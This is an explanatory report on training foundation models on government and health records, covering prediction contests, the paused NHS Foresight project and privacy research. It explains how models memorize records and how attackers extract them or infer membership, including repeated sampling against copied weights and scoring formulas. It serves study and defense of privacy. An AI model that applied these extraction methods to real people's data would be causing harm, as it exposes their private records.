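| Logistic regression (baseline) | Age, sex, partnership, education, whether the person had children and the age of the youngest | 0.19 |
| Gradient-boosted trees (winner) | About 100 variables that the team chose by hand | 0.59 |
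| Life-sequence model, 8 million weights | Event sequences for the person, their parents and their partner | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned language model, about 8 billion weights | A short written life history, plus the prediction of a boosted-tree model | 0.57 |

Gradient-boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The winning team used a standard software package with its default settings. The life-sequence model followed life2vec's approach. Its developers trained it from random weights on about 19 million life sequences, then fine-tuned it to predict births.

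The language model's score is weak evidence that language models predict well from such records. The developers rewrote each person's records as a "book of life" of about three pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, on the books. Each book included a phrase giving the probability that a boosted-tree model had calculated for that person. The developers reported that this phrase accounted for most of the performance, and that the language model did worse without it.

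The life-sequence model's 0.57 is more impressive because nobody had to work out which 100 facts bear on having children, yet it scored within 0.02 of people who had done that work. An agency with hundreds of questions and few analysts might value the saved work more than the extra 0.02. The contest could not measure the saved work because it covered only one question.

Part of the gap between the F1 scores of 0.19 and 0.59 comes from the choice of cut-off. The baseline flagged only people whose estimated chance of having a child was above one half, whereas the winners chose the cut-off that gave the best F1. A measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off is the chance that a model ranks a random new parent above a random person who had no child. By that measure the baseline scored 0.79 and the winner 0.89, so the detailed registers helped a good deal but didn't make the predictions three times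 as good.

### What the registers lacked

The top five models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child, and combining models did not improve the predictions. Since such different methods made the same mistakes, the data probably lack the information needed to avoid them.

A survey of far fewer people contained some of that information. In a separate part of the contest, teams made the same prediction for 1,382 members of a Dutch survey panel, and the best model had an F1 score of 0.76. That score isn't directly comparable with the register score, because a larger share of the survey sample had children and F1 rises when the outcome is more common. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey score fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the registers. When they ran both winning models on the same people, the survey model made smaller errors.

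The survey's advantage was that it included people's answers about whether and when they wanted a child, which tax returns lack. A baseline that used only those answers scored 0.64, better than most of the models that teams had submitted for the survey.

Chance also limits prediction. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which each person's age, partnership status and intentions were known exactly, and only the time taken to conceive, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure were left to chance. For the register population, the best possible F1 was 0.96 if 1% of births came from failed contraception, and 0.88 if 17% did. The real models scored well below even the lower figure. This gap does not show how much a bigger model could improve, because the simulated predictions used people's intentions, which no register records, and the simulation left out unpredictable events such as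 redundancies and break-ups.

### How much the extra records added

Training on everyone is the most controversial part of the proposal, so it matters how much the last few million records improve predictions. Sivak and colleagues retrained the winning model on random samples of different sizes. Its F1 was 0.50 with a sample as small as the survey's and rose as they added people, but the gains were marginal beyond about 100,000 people, roughly 2.5% of the four million in the training set. For a question like this one, an agency could leave more than 90% of people out of the training data with very little loss in performance, and the model could not memorize the records of those left out.

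One reason for caution about that figure is that the outcome was common. A sample of 100,000 included about 15,000 people who had a child. An agency would need three million records to collect 15,000 cases of something that happens to one person in 200. Coverage of the whole population is therefore most useful for rare diseases and unusual kinds of fraud.

The figure also comes from boosted trees, and larger foundation models may keep learning after trees have stopped. The contest's foundation models were small. The teams worked in 2024 inside a secure part of the Dutch national supercomputer, where they had to book time five days ahead. A third team that tried to use its graphics processors, the chips that large models need, produced no valid entry, mainly because of such complications. During the contest the teams had only about 1,200 hours on machines with four such processors each, and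 the language model used roughly all of them. The life-sequence model used about 4,000 hours after the deadline, when more time was available. Much stronger open language models exist now. According to Real World Data Science's *NHS foundation AI* (2025), a Microsoft preprint found that models trained on health records improve predictably with scale, as chatbots do. That is a reason to expect larger models to do better than small ones on medical data, but it does not show that they would beat good trees or that predictions of births would improve in the same way.

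Training on the full data may have helped a little. When Sivak and colleagues gave the survey model the register model's predictions as an extra input, its score improved if the register model had been trained on all four million people, but not if it had been trained on 500,000. The test group had only 395 people, so the difference could easily be noise.

The organisers also found a flaw that anyone training on government records should expect to encounter. Statistics Netherlands identifies unmarried couples who live together partly by whether they later have a child, so a field describing someone's household in 2020 could contain a trace of a birth in 2021. When the organisers removed the people this might affect, the winner's score fell only from 0.59 to 0.58 and the language model's from 0.57 to 0.54, but one weaker entry dropped from 0.50 to 0.36. Those couples may have been easier to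 predict, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had relied on the leaked information. An agency that overlooks a similar flaw could end up with a model that does well in testing but badly in use, when the records don't yet contain traces of the outcome.

### Why a German study found large gains

In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) reported a much bigger advantage for a language model. They used a long-running German household survey, with 65,606 people who each had at least ten recorded life events. They wrote every event in ordinary words, such as the name of an occupation or a diagnosis, and fine-tuned an open language model with 24 billion weights on the histories. The idea was that a model trained on a large part of the internet has already learned that nursing is a health job and that apprenticeships end in certificates, so it needs fewer life histories to train on.

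Given part of a person's history, the model predicted the next event and the person's age when it happened. It got both right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the best competing model, which used boosted trees. The abstract describes this as a threefold improvement, but the figures in the paper's table show an improvement of about 2.4 times. When only the type of event was scored, the gap was much smaller, at 61.6% against 58.2%, so nearly all the advantage came from predicting timing.

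Some of that probably comes from how Liu and colleagues built the task. Their data gives every spell of school, work or military service a start and an end, so many "next events" are the end of something already under way, often on a fixed timetable. People with no record of retiring early received a retirement event at exactly 67. A model that reads the whole sequence can learn these timings to the year. The tree-based alternative used one model to predict the event and another to predict the age, and the age model did not take the event as an input. Such a model tends to predict an average age across the possible events. If someone's next event is likely to be either a job change at 31 or a divorce at 45, the average of 38 is wrong for both.

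The trees' data also had less detail than the language model's, covering only the counts and types of events. For example, the language model's data included the fact that someone had trained as a mechanical engineer, while the trees' data showed only that the person's education had ended. The researchers fixed the trees' settings in advance, and nobody was competing to improve the trees.

These problems don't make the German result false. The model was much better at predicting that the next event would be a death, with 29.8% accuracy against 10.3%, and 67-year rules can't explain that difference. Knowledge from ordinary text should also help most with a dataset like this survey, because 65,000 people are few to learn from. The Dutch contest is the better guide for a government with millions of records, because it had the data a government would have, a question with a definite answer, and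 competing models whose makers were trying to win. The most useful next experiment would be to run the German method on the Dutch registers, with life histories longer than three pages and without the boosted-tree prediction in the text.

Liu and colleagues identified two problems that would matter to any agency considering such a model for predictions about individuals. The model produces one future for each person, with no reliable indication of how likely that future is. It also reproduced the pay gap between men and women, but they couldn't tell whether it had learned the gap from the German data or from its earlier training on text.

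### Health records and the English test that stopped

Foundation models ought to do best at predicting health. Illnesses develop in stages that a sequence of records can capture, and diagnoses are usually recorded, unlike a wish for children. life2vec predicted deaths better for people with more health events in their records. The Dutch contest could not examine this because its organisers withheld medical data as too sensitive.

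A project in England might have shown what a model trained on population records can predict. NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* announced in May 2025 that researchers were training a model called Foresight on hospital admissions, Covid vaccinations and other National Health Service (NHS) data. The model learns by predicting the next event in a patient's history, and the researchers wanted it to predict events such as heart attacks, hospital stays and new diagnoses across groups of patients. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports data on 57 million people, with more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types recorded between November 2018 and December 2023. The research team's poster, *Foresight-SDE* (Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues), reports 51 million patients and 13 billion events. Neither source explains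 the difference.

The poster lists three uses: forecasting demand, sorting patients by risk, and "trial emulation", or using the model to estimate what would have happened to patients under a different treatment. Trial emulation is the closest anyone has come to building the model Stanger described, which learns which treatments work from a whole population's history.

The controls were stricter than any the auditors found at the agencies DOGE entered. NHS England removed direct identifiers and kept the data in its secure data environment, where the trained model also had to stay. Amazon's cloud business and the software company Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to the data or the model.

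The objection that stopped the project was about where the data had come from. Part of it was a collection of family doctors' records that the NHS had assembled in 2020 for Covid purposes. medConfidential's complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), described the collection as the entire coded medical history that family doctors held for every patient who hadn't opted out. medConfidential campaigns for patient confidentiality and is not a neutral source, but doctors' leaders also objected to this use of the records. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) had not known that the Covid data was being used to train an AI model, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following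 GP data concerns*. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the regulator.

NHS England paused the project in June 2025 while its data protection officer reviewed it. NHS England told Pulse that patient privacy was central to the work and that strict controls were in place. RCGP (2025) acknowledged that AI could improve care and reduce family doctors' workload, but warned that a loss of patients' trust would undermine any advance.

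Who approved the work is also in dispute. medConfidential argued that Health Data Research UK, the charity coordinating the research, had passed the project through its own board under a broad approval from the pandemic, so NHS England's independent advisory group never considered it. According to the complaint, which cites the group's published minutes, NHS England then closed that route to approval. When the group examined other projects the charity had passed, it declined to support most of them.

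The complaint gave an example of why removing names doesn't settle the privacy question. A woman who has had three children is probably the only person in the country with those three delivery dates, and anyone who knows the dates could find her and read everything else in her file. The regulator, the ICO, withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

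medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that nobody has submitted the project for fresh approval. The group also says that a preprint the researchers posted in August 2026 has no results in it, because they had not asked staff to check any outputs for release before the pause. The team may well have seen good results inside the secure environment. If the account is right, though, people outside still have no checked comparison between Foresight and a simpler model, more than a year and a half after ministers praised it. medConfidential asks what the praise was based on, and that is a reasonable thing to ask.

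### What follows for tax and benefits records

The Dutch registers included taxes, jobs and social benefits, so the contest is fairly direct evidence about such records. It supports joining them, since the winning model drew on several registers and clearly beat a baseline that used only a few basic facts. It doesn't support the idea that a foundation model is needed for this benefit. Training on a hundred well-chosen variables from a sample of the population worked as well or better, with a small fraction of the computation and far fewer people's histories.

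The errors matter more to an agency than the ranking of methods. Of every 175 people the best model predicted would have a child, 79 did not. That error rate may be tolerable for a planner estimating how many school places a town will need, because mistakes in both directions partly cancel out in a total. If SSA used predictions that accurate to decide whose disability payments to suspend, nearly half of the suspensions would be wrong.

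Detecting overpayments could be easier than predicting births. If someone receiving disability payments goes back to work, a simple rule that matches wage reports against those payments finds them without a predictive model, because the consolidated records already contain the answer. Detecting deliberate fraud could be harder than predicting births, since the person committing it controls much of what goes into the record.

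Births are also recorded more reliably than fraud. Nearly every Dutch birth is registered, so the teams trained their models on what had happened. Agencies learn of a fraud only when someone investigates, so a model trained on past cases would learn partly who commits fraud and partly whom examiners chose to investigate. Testing it on more past cases would not separate the two.

One prediction about births can't show how well foundation models would detect cancer early or spot a false invoice, or whether one model serving a hundred purposes would be cheaper than a hundred small ones. It also has no bearing on Stanger's larger claim that such a model could work out what a policy would cause. Neither life2vec nor the Dutch and German studies tested the effect of changing anything. An agency could start with a modest experiment on its own files. It could take 100,000 old benefit reviews that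 examiners had picked at random, so that the results didn't depend on whom they suspected, and train boosted trees and a foundation model on all but the latest year. It could then test both on that year to see whether the foundation model did enough better to justify training it on records from outside the agency.

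## How a model memorizes records and how they are extracted

The Danish and Dutch teams wanted their models to learn how people's lives tend to unfold. A model can also memorize details about particular people, and someone with access to it may be able to extract them. Researchers have tested for this since 2018, mostly on models trained on web text. Work published in 2026 sharply lowered some earlier estimates because many tests had counted correct guesses as memorized facts.

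### Why training stores some examples

Most of the improvement in a model's predictions during training comes from patterns that many people share. After a long medical leave and the end of a job in Joan's history, a well-trained model might give "disability claim" a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.7. Nothing else in her file points to casino winnings, so the model might give that token a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. Other people's records help very little in predicting the winnings, so the training software can lower that loss only by adjusting the weights in a way that is specific to Joan, which amounts to storing the fact.

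Rare facts therefore produce the strongest push towards memorization. The effect may not last, because training continues on millions of other records and each one shifts the weights a little. Carlini, Liu and colleagues observed this in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). They planted a sentence containing a random nine-digit number in a small collection of financial news, trained a model on it, and checked after every batch of text how strongly the model had memorized the number. Memorization jumped after the batch containing the number, then mostly faded until the number appeared again. Researchers call such a planted secret a canary.

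A model retains a fact if training repeats it often enough to outweigh forgetting. The best evidence on how often comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. *Hubble* planted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions in the data, each a randomly chosen 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the number was random, differences in how well the models memorized the texts show the effect of repetition, and the texts that appeared 0 times show how well a model does by guessing.

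Some of the biographies described invented people, each with nine attributes such as a birthplace, a university, a birthday and a random identity code. When a biography appeared 16 times in the smaller dataset, a tester who already knew most of the person's details could extract a missing one from the 8-billion-weight model with close to 100% accuracy. A tester who knew only the name did much worse.

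Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized a fact less strongly than models trained on 100 billion tokens when the number of copies was the same, so a fact's frequency relative to the whole dataset matters more than the raw count. Models with more parameters memorized facts after fewer copies. Text that appeared only in the first quarter of training was no longer memorized by the end, while text that appeared only in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread through the whole run.

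Wei and colleagues advised developers to dilute sensitive text in a large dataset and to put it early in training. A government could not follow this advice very far. A model trained only on people's records has no harmless text to dilute them, and some of those records must come last. An agency that fine-tunes a web-trained model on case files puts every sensitive record at the end of training, the worst position for memorization in the Hubble tests.

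The size of a national dataset helps limit memorization. At 1,000 tokens a person, records for the US population would total 330 billion tokens, and a fact that occurs once in that much text should have only a faint effect on the model. It may still have some effect, since Wei and colleagues detected the effect of a single copy on some of their test questions.

### Measuring what a model has stored

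Two measures of memorization are in common use. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) gives the definition of the first, which dates from 2021. A model has *k*-eidetically memorized a string if someone can extract the string from it and the string appears in at most *k* training examples. A low *k* is worse for privacy because the name of a capital city appears in thousands of documents, while a particular person's phone number may appear in only one.

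Merging records can lower *k*, because this measure counts examples rather than appearances. If 12 files containing Joan's Social Security number go into training separately, *k* for her number is 12. If the developer joins the files into one long sequence, *k* is 1, although the number appears in training just as often.

The other measure, exposure, also works on secrets that nobody has managed to extract. The tester lists every value the secret could have had, uses the model to work out how probable each one is, and sorts them from most to least probable. Then

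exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value).

A random nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the true number ranks first, log₂ of its rank is 0 and its exposure is 29.9 bits, the maximum. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits. If it ranks halfway down the list, which is typical when the model was not trained on it, its exposure is 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

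The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates on the list. A thief who already has the last four digits of Joan's Social Security number faces only 100,000 possibilities, so the maximum falls to 16.6 bits, even though the thief is much closer to having the number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) also warns that exposure is a rank, not a probability of recovery. Carlini and colleagues' canary, 281265017, ranked first among the billion candidates, and the runner-up differed from it by one digit. Yet the model's most probable first digit was 0, so a user who let it finish the sentence would have seen a different number.

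Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for finishing sentences in emails, which was trained on the messages of millions of users. They found no sign that the model had memorized canaries that appeared about once in a billion sequences. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. At that exposure, about a million wrong candidates for a nine-digit number would rank ahead of the right one.

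In 2021 Carlini and others extracted training text, including personal details, from OpenAI's GPT-2. By 2023 they had shown that memorization increases with the size of the model, the number of times a text is repeated in the training data, and the length of the prompt. Later work has mostly confirmed these trends, but they measured the rates on models that nobody would now choose to train on government records.

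### How much could fit

A model's size limits how much it can memorize. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small models with 100,000 to 20 million weights on random sequences. Random sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model can improve at predicting them only by memorizing them. The total memorized grew with the amount of data until it reached a ceiling proportional to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight.

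If that figure holds for a model of 70 billion weights trained on the records of 330 million people, the model could store 252 billion bits (70 billion × 3.6), or 31.5 billion bytes. Divided equally, that is 764 bits, or about 95 bytes, for each person, which is roughly a line of typed text or 25 nine-digit numbers. The life-sequence model in the Dutch contest was far smaller, with 8 million weights that could store 28.8 million bits. That is about 1.5 bits for each of the 19 million life sequences it trained on, less than the 3.3 bits needed to store a single decimal digit.

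The figure of 3.6 bits per weight is at the high end of the estimates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier estimates of 2 to 4 bits per weight, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 in a test with random labels.

| Model and population | Bits per person at 0.78 per weight | At 2 per weight | At 3.6 per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, 330 million people | 165 | 424 | 764 |
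| 8 billion weights, 330 million people | 19 | 48 | 87 |
| 8 million weights, 19 million lives | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

When fine-tuning a model, developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones, called an adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) puts an adapter's capacity at a minimum of about 2 bits per added weight. An adapter of 10 million weights is small enough to attach to an email. If it were trained on the 200,000 overpayment cases imagined earlier, it would have room for about 100 bits per case, enough to store three nine-digit numbers.

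These averages hide a lot of variation, because models don't divide their storage equally among their training data. If the Dutch model had used all its capacity for nine-digit numbers, it could have stored one for each of about 960,000 people, or one in 20, and nothing about anyone else. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers could reconstruct certain copyrighted books almost entirely from publicly available models. Carlini and colleagues' smallest model had about 600,000 weights, far too few to store its 5 megabytes of training text, but it still completed a planted Social Security number when given the first two to four digits.

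The average also doesn't reflect how little a model needs to store about a predictable life. The model can predict most entries in most files from earlier ones using general patterns, so it only needs to store the surprises. An event to which the model would otherwise give a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits, so 764 bits could hold 76 such events, which for a person like Joan might be everything a stranger could not have guessed.

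However, a model that is learning well does not fill its capacity with individual records. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment on real text, memorization of particular sequences rose until the data exceeded the model's capacity, then fell as the model learned reusable patterns instead. The 95 bytes is therefore closer to an upper limit than to the amount a model should be expected to memorize.

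### Getting records back out

A model continues the text it receives. If an attacker supplies the words that came just before a stored fact in the training data, the model is likely to produce that fact next. An attacker therefore usually needs to know something about the target already, which is why a name alone worked much less well in Hubble than a nearly complete biography.

How much someone can extract depends as much on their access to the model as on what they already know. A chatbot user sees only the model's replies, and the operator can log the questions and limit their number. Someone who has copied the weights can run the model unmonitored for as long as they can pay for the computing, and can read the exact probability the model assigns to every token.

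Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose that a correct record comes out with probability *p* on each try. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an attacker has a 0.1% chance of extracting a record on each attempt, the chance of succeeding at least once is 63% after 1,000 attempts and more than 99% after 5,000. A privacy test that tries each query only once would nearly always classify this record as safe. Most earlier evaluations used a single query or took only the most probable answer, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*.

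However, an attacker with 1,000 different answers still has to work out which one is true. Al Sahili and colleagues tested whether software could pick it out. They gave a model of 1.3 billion weights the first half of each of 1,000 passages that had appeared once in its training data, generated 20 possible endings for each, and ranked them. In the best case, the top-ranked ending was exactly right for 50.7% of the passages. The passages came from a benchmark of text already classed as memorized, so this rate doesn't apply to once-seen text in general. Elaborate ranking methods borrowed from membership inference hardly improved on choosing the most probable ending.

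### A stored fact or a good guess

If a model gives maria.rossi@gmail.com as Maria Rossi's email address, it may have memorized the address or guessed it from the most common pattern for email addresses. In January 2026 Luo, Chen and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tried to distinguish these cases in 32 languages. They used three models of up to 13 billion weights whose full web training data is public, and collected names, email addresses and phone numbers from that data.

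They first gave each model the 100 tokens that had come before an email address or phone number in training. The largest model then produced the right email address 1.08% of the time and the right phone number 0.23% of the time. They also measured how much of each answer already appeared in the prompt. This overlap averaged 90% for the email addresses the model got right and 50% for the rest. When they kept only the cases where less than half of the address appeared in the prompt, the success rate fell almost to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed from them by a digit or two.

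Asking for someone's details by name worked even less often. The models gave the right email address at most about 0.06% of the time, and about 80% of the correct addresses were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the person's name. Models also produced correct details for people who were not in the training data when the prompt contained strong enough cues. Luo and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had substantially overestimated the privacy risk.

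This is the most important correction to the earlier literature, and its main point is hard to dispute, because a model can't have memorized people it never saw. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only from the models' outputs and did not examine weights or fine-tune anything. Their objection is also weaker when the secret is random. No cue in Joan's file indicates her Social Security number, so a model that produced it from her name and address would almost certainly have stored it. Hubble's random identity codes, and its biographies that appeared 0 times, also guard against mistaking a guess for memorization. A correct guess can still hurt the person it describes, but that is attribute inference, and removing the person's record from the training data would not prevent it.

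Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) turned the distinction into a general test in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. They run the same extraction attempt on text the model trained on and on closely matched text it cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training ended. A training passage counts as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than all but a chosen small share of the unseen passages. They asked OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, for the next ten tokens of Wikipedia passages. It got 7.54% right for training passages and 1.84% for unseen ones, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were text the model could predict without having memorized it.

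Their method also finds memorization that no attacker could use. In tests of Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion weights, some passages from books qualified as memorized even though the chance of generating them was as low as one in 10²¹. At a billion tries a second, an attacker would wait about 30,000 years for one success. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the word "extractable" for text that passes the matched test and would almost certainly appear within a realistic number of tries. The record with a 0.1% chance per try would meet that standard for a thief who has the weights, but might not for a user limited to 100 questions a day.

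Their approach helps in interpreting the other January 2026 study of personal data, *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, by Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, which is relevant here because it used real sensitive records. The researchers fine-tuned several open models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital, on 2,553 pathology reports and on about 30,000 synthetic financial documents. In each dataset, the names of patients or customers appeared only in the input text, never in the answers the models were trained to give. The researchers then gave a model the 50 tokens that preceded a name and checked whether it produced the name.

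The fine-tuned models produced correct patient names, but so did the models before fine-tuning. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 produced 13 correct names from the private discharge summaries before fine-tuning, when they were presumably not in its training data, and 8 afterward. Smaller models produced more correct answers after fine-tuning. When the researchers also gave the first letter of each name, a 1-billion-weight model went from 25 correct answers to 91, but the 91 included only 15 different names, the same number as before. Fine-tuning clearly made the small models more likely to produce certain names, but this is much weaker evidence that they had stored a large part of the patient list.

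Szep and colleagues also found that the number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. Repetition was decisive in Hubble, but there Wei and colleagues repeated whole texts, with the same facts in the same order. In a hospital's files, a name may recur in page headers that contribute nothing to the task, and the German researchers found that models memorized those names only when trained with steps about ten times larger.

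### What comes out when nobody is trying

Most of these tests prompted a model with part of someone's real text to get it to produce the rest. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, studied what models reproduce in ordinary use. They checked every output from three open models against the models' complete training data and compared five ways to begin generation: no prompt, one common word, everyday sentences, sentences close in subject to the training data, and the first 50 tokens of real training documents.

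When the models were prompted with everyday sentences, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 consisted of a training passage of 50 tokens or more, compared with 14 to 52 in 10,000 for real openings. With no prompt, the models reproduced at least as much training text as they did with real openings in three of four comparisons. Most of that text occurs many times in the training data, such as software licences, code and templates.

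Language models tend to memorize text that recurs in their training data, such as software licences. In government files, the recurring text is the wording and layout of the forms. Without a prompt, a model trained on these files would probably produce the standard wording of a benefits letter or the usual order of entries in a tax history, which harms nobody. The danger is that it may fill in the blanks with a real person's details. An invented income is harmless too, but a reader can't tell it from a real one without checking the records.

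### From web pages to forms

*Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which tests models that predict people's movements, notes that research on memorization has concentrated on ordinary language. Records differ from web text in ways that both raise and lower the risk.

Government records often repeat the same information. *The Book of Life approach* (2025) reports that one Dutch register holds about 350 million yearly education records for a population file of about 20 million people, or about 17 per person. For most adults, those records are presumably the same every year. If the developer also put relatives' events into each person's sequence, as the Dutch life-sequence team did, a mother's illness would appear in her son's sequence as well as her own.

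Consolidation also repeats the same fact in different forms. Joan's departure from the hospital would appear in her personnel file as a separation, in her tax records as a fall in wages and in her disability claim as the date she stopped work. When Wei and colleagues repeated their biographies many times in training, the tester who knew only a person's name did better if the copies were reworded than if they were exact. A model seems to associate a fact with a person more strongly when the fact is stated in several ways than when a single fixed passage is repeated.

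The rigid layout of records may also help an attacker. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) reports that translated versions of the original text could be used to extract email addresses, phone numbers and social media handles, but that success dropped sharply without the original wording, even in the same language. This gives web text some protection, since few attackers know exactly what preceded a phone number on an old web page. Tax returns have much less of this protection because the government publishes the form.

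In *When Tables Leak*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied language models that generate artificial tables, which organisations sometimes share in place of real ones. The models often copied strings of digits from the real rows, whether the developer had fine-tuned them on the table or the rows were only in the prompt. Someone with only the artificial table could often work out whose rows the model had been given. A long match is unlikely to be chance because every digit in a table carries information, whereas a small change in a sentence's wording may mean nothing.

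However, records are so predictable that naive tests would greatly overstate leakage. For most adults, the next yearly entry shows the same employer, the same address and slightly higher pay, and any decent model will predict that correctly even for someone whose records it was not trained on. An agency can correct for this more easily than researchers who study web text, because it can leave a random group of people out of the training data and run the same extraction attempts on them. It would have to leave out whole households, as Sivak and colleagues did when they divided up the Dutch registers, because otherwise the training data would still include facts about the excluded people from their relatives' records.

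The risk also depends heavily on what the developer puts into the sequences. A model trained on Joan's tokens could not reveal her exact wages or Social Security number, because her sequence contains neither, but it might reveal the rest of her history. SSA's case files contain her name, her doctors' reports and her Social Security number. A chatbot fine-tuned on the text of those files is more likely to memorize some of this because the dataset is small and comes late in training.

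## Inferring facts about a person from a model

Someone can learn about Joan from a model without recovering any of her file. Suppose SSA trained a model on the cases of people it had investigated for fraud. A neighbour who used membership inference to establish that Joan's case was in the training data would learn that SSA had investigated her, even if the model never output anything about her. Attribute inference uses known facts about a person to guess an unknown one. The neighbour could enter Joan's age, her job and the date she stopped work into a model trained on everyone's records, and prompt it for the most likely diagnosis. The answer "depression" would be a guess, perhaps a good one, at something Joan had told only her doctors.

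Extracting a detail word for word is possible only if the model's weights store it. Membership inference needs only a slight change in the model's behaviour caused by training on the record. Attribute inference may need nothing from the person's own record, because the model can guess from other people's records.

### How a membership test works

Models tend to be slightly more confident about records in their training data than about similar records outside it. A tester can use this to infer whether Joan's record was in the training data, but must already have the record or a good part of it. The tester enters it into the model and notes the probability the model gives to the right answer, for example that examiners upheld an overpayment in her case. A high probability alone proves little, because her case may be easy to predict. So the tester trains a set of reference models on similar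 data, half with Joan's record and half without. If the target model's probability resembles those from the models trained with her record, her record was probably in its training data.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, a study published in *Nature* in June, measured how well this works against one person at a time. They converted each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and calculated

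score = Φ((m_in − m_out) / √(s_in² + s_out²)).

Here m_in and s_in are the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds from models trained with the person's record, m_out and s_out are the same for models trained without it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The score is the chance that a model trained with the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means certainty.

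Suppose the reference models typically give Joan's outcome a probability of 88% if they trained on her record and 73% if they didn't. These probabilities are 2.0 and 1.0 in log-odds. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, her score is Φ(1.41), or 0.92. If her record raised the probability only from 73% to 75%, her score would be 0.56, and the test would be almost useless for telling whether a model trained on her record.

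Training hundreds of reference models takes a lot of computation, but newer versions of the test need only one or two. Knolle and colleagues attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models using a single ready-made reference model, and the attack doesn't need a graphics processor. The scores across all records were 0.61 and 0.65. These scores are hard to compare with the others in the study because the people in the training data and the people outside it came from different hospitals.

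### Membership matters when the group is selective

For a model pretrained on the whole population's records, a perfect membership test would reveal only that Joan has a government file, as everyone does. Knolle and colleagues make this point about medicine, where revealing membership may be harmless if the training data covers a general population, but membership in the training data of a model that predicts how well a cancer treatment will work reveals that a person has cancer. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) likewise singles out training groups defined by a condition.

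Many government datasets cover only a selected group, so learning that someone's record was in the training data can reveal something about them. A foreign intelligence service with a list of federal employees could use a model trained on security-clearance forms to find out which of them had applied for clearance. A landlord might want to know who had claimed disability benefits. Investigations are also at risk, because a suspect knows his own details well and might learn that investigators had a file on him by testing those details against a fraud model.

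Even if a foundation model is trained on everyone's records, adapting it to a smaller dataset can make membership revealing. If an agency fine-tunes the model on 200,000 decided overpayment cases, finding out that a person's record was in that dataset reveals that they had an overpayment case. Absence can also be revealing. Under the consent rule that EPIC proposes, a person missing from an otherwise complete dataset has probably refused consent. A random sample avoids both problems because membership shows only that the agency happened to select that person.

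### How a safe average can hide exposed people

The tests published in October 2025 were fairly reassuring. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) studied EHRMamba2, a model trained on hospital histories recorded as standard codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests. These codes are similar to the tokens a developer would make from Joan's records. The study gave each of 10,000 histories a membership score based on the entries to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Histories from the training data scored marginally higher than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant, even though the test used up to 1,024 tokens per history.

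In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested whether 10,000 question-and-answer pairs used to fine-tune a language model on hospital records could be distinguished from 10,000 other pairs. The test scored 0.54. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of the pairs from outside the training data, it correctly flagged 1.46% of the pairs from the training data. An older paper, *De-identification is not enough*, reports a higher score of 0.79 against a model that assigned diagnosis codes to hospital notes, although the notes had been stripped of identifying details.

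All these figures are averages, so they show little about the worst case. If a test identifies ten people out of 10,000 with certainty and does no better than guessing on the rest, its average score is 0.5005, which any auditor would pass.

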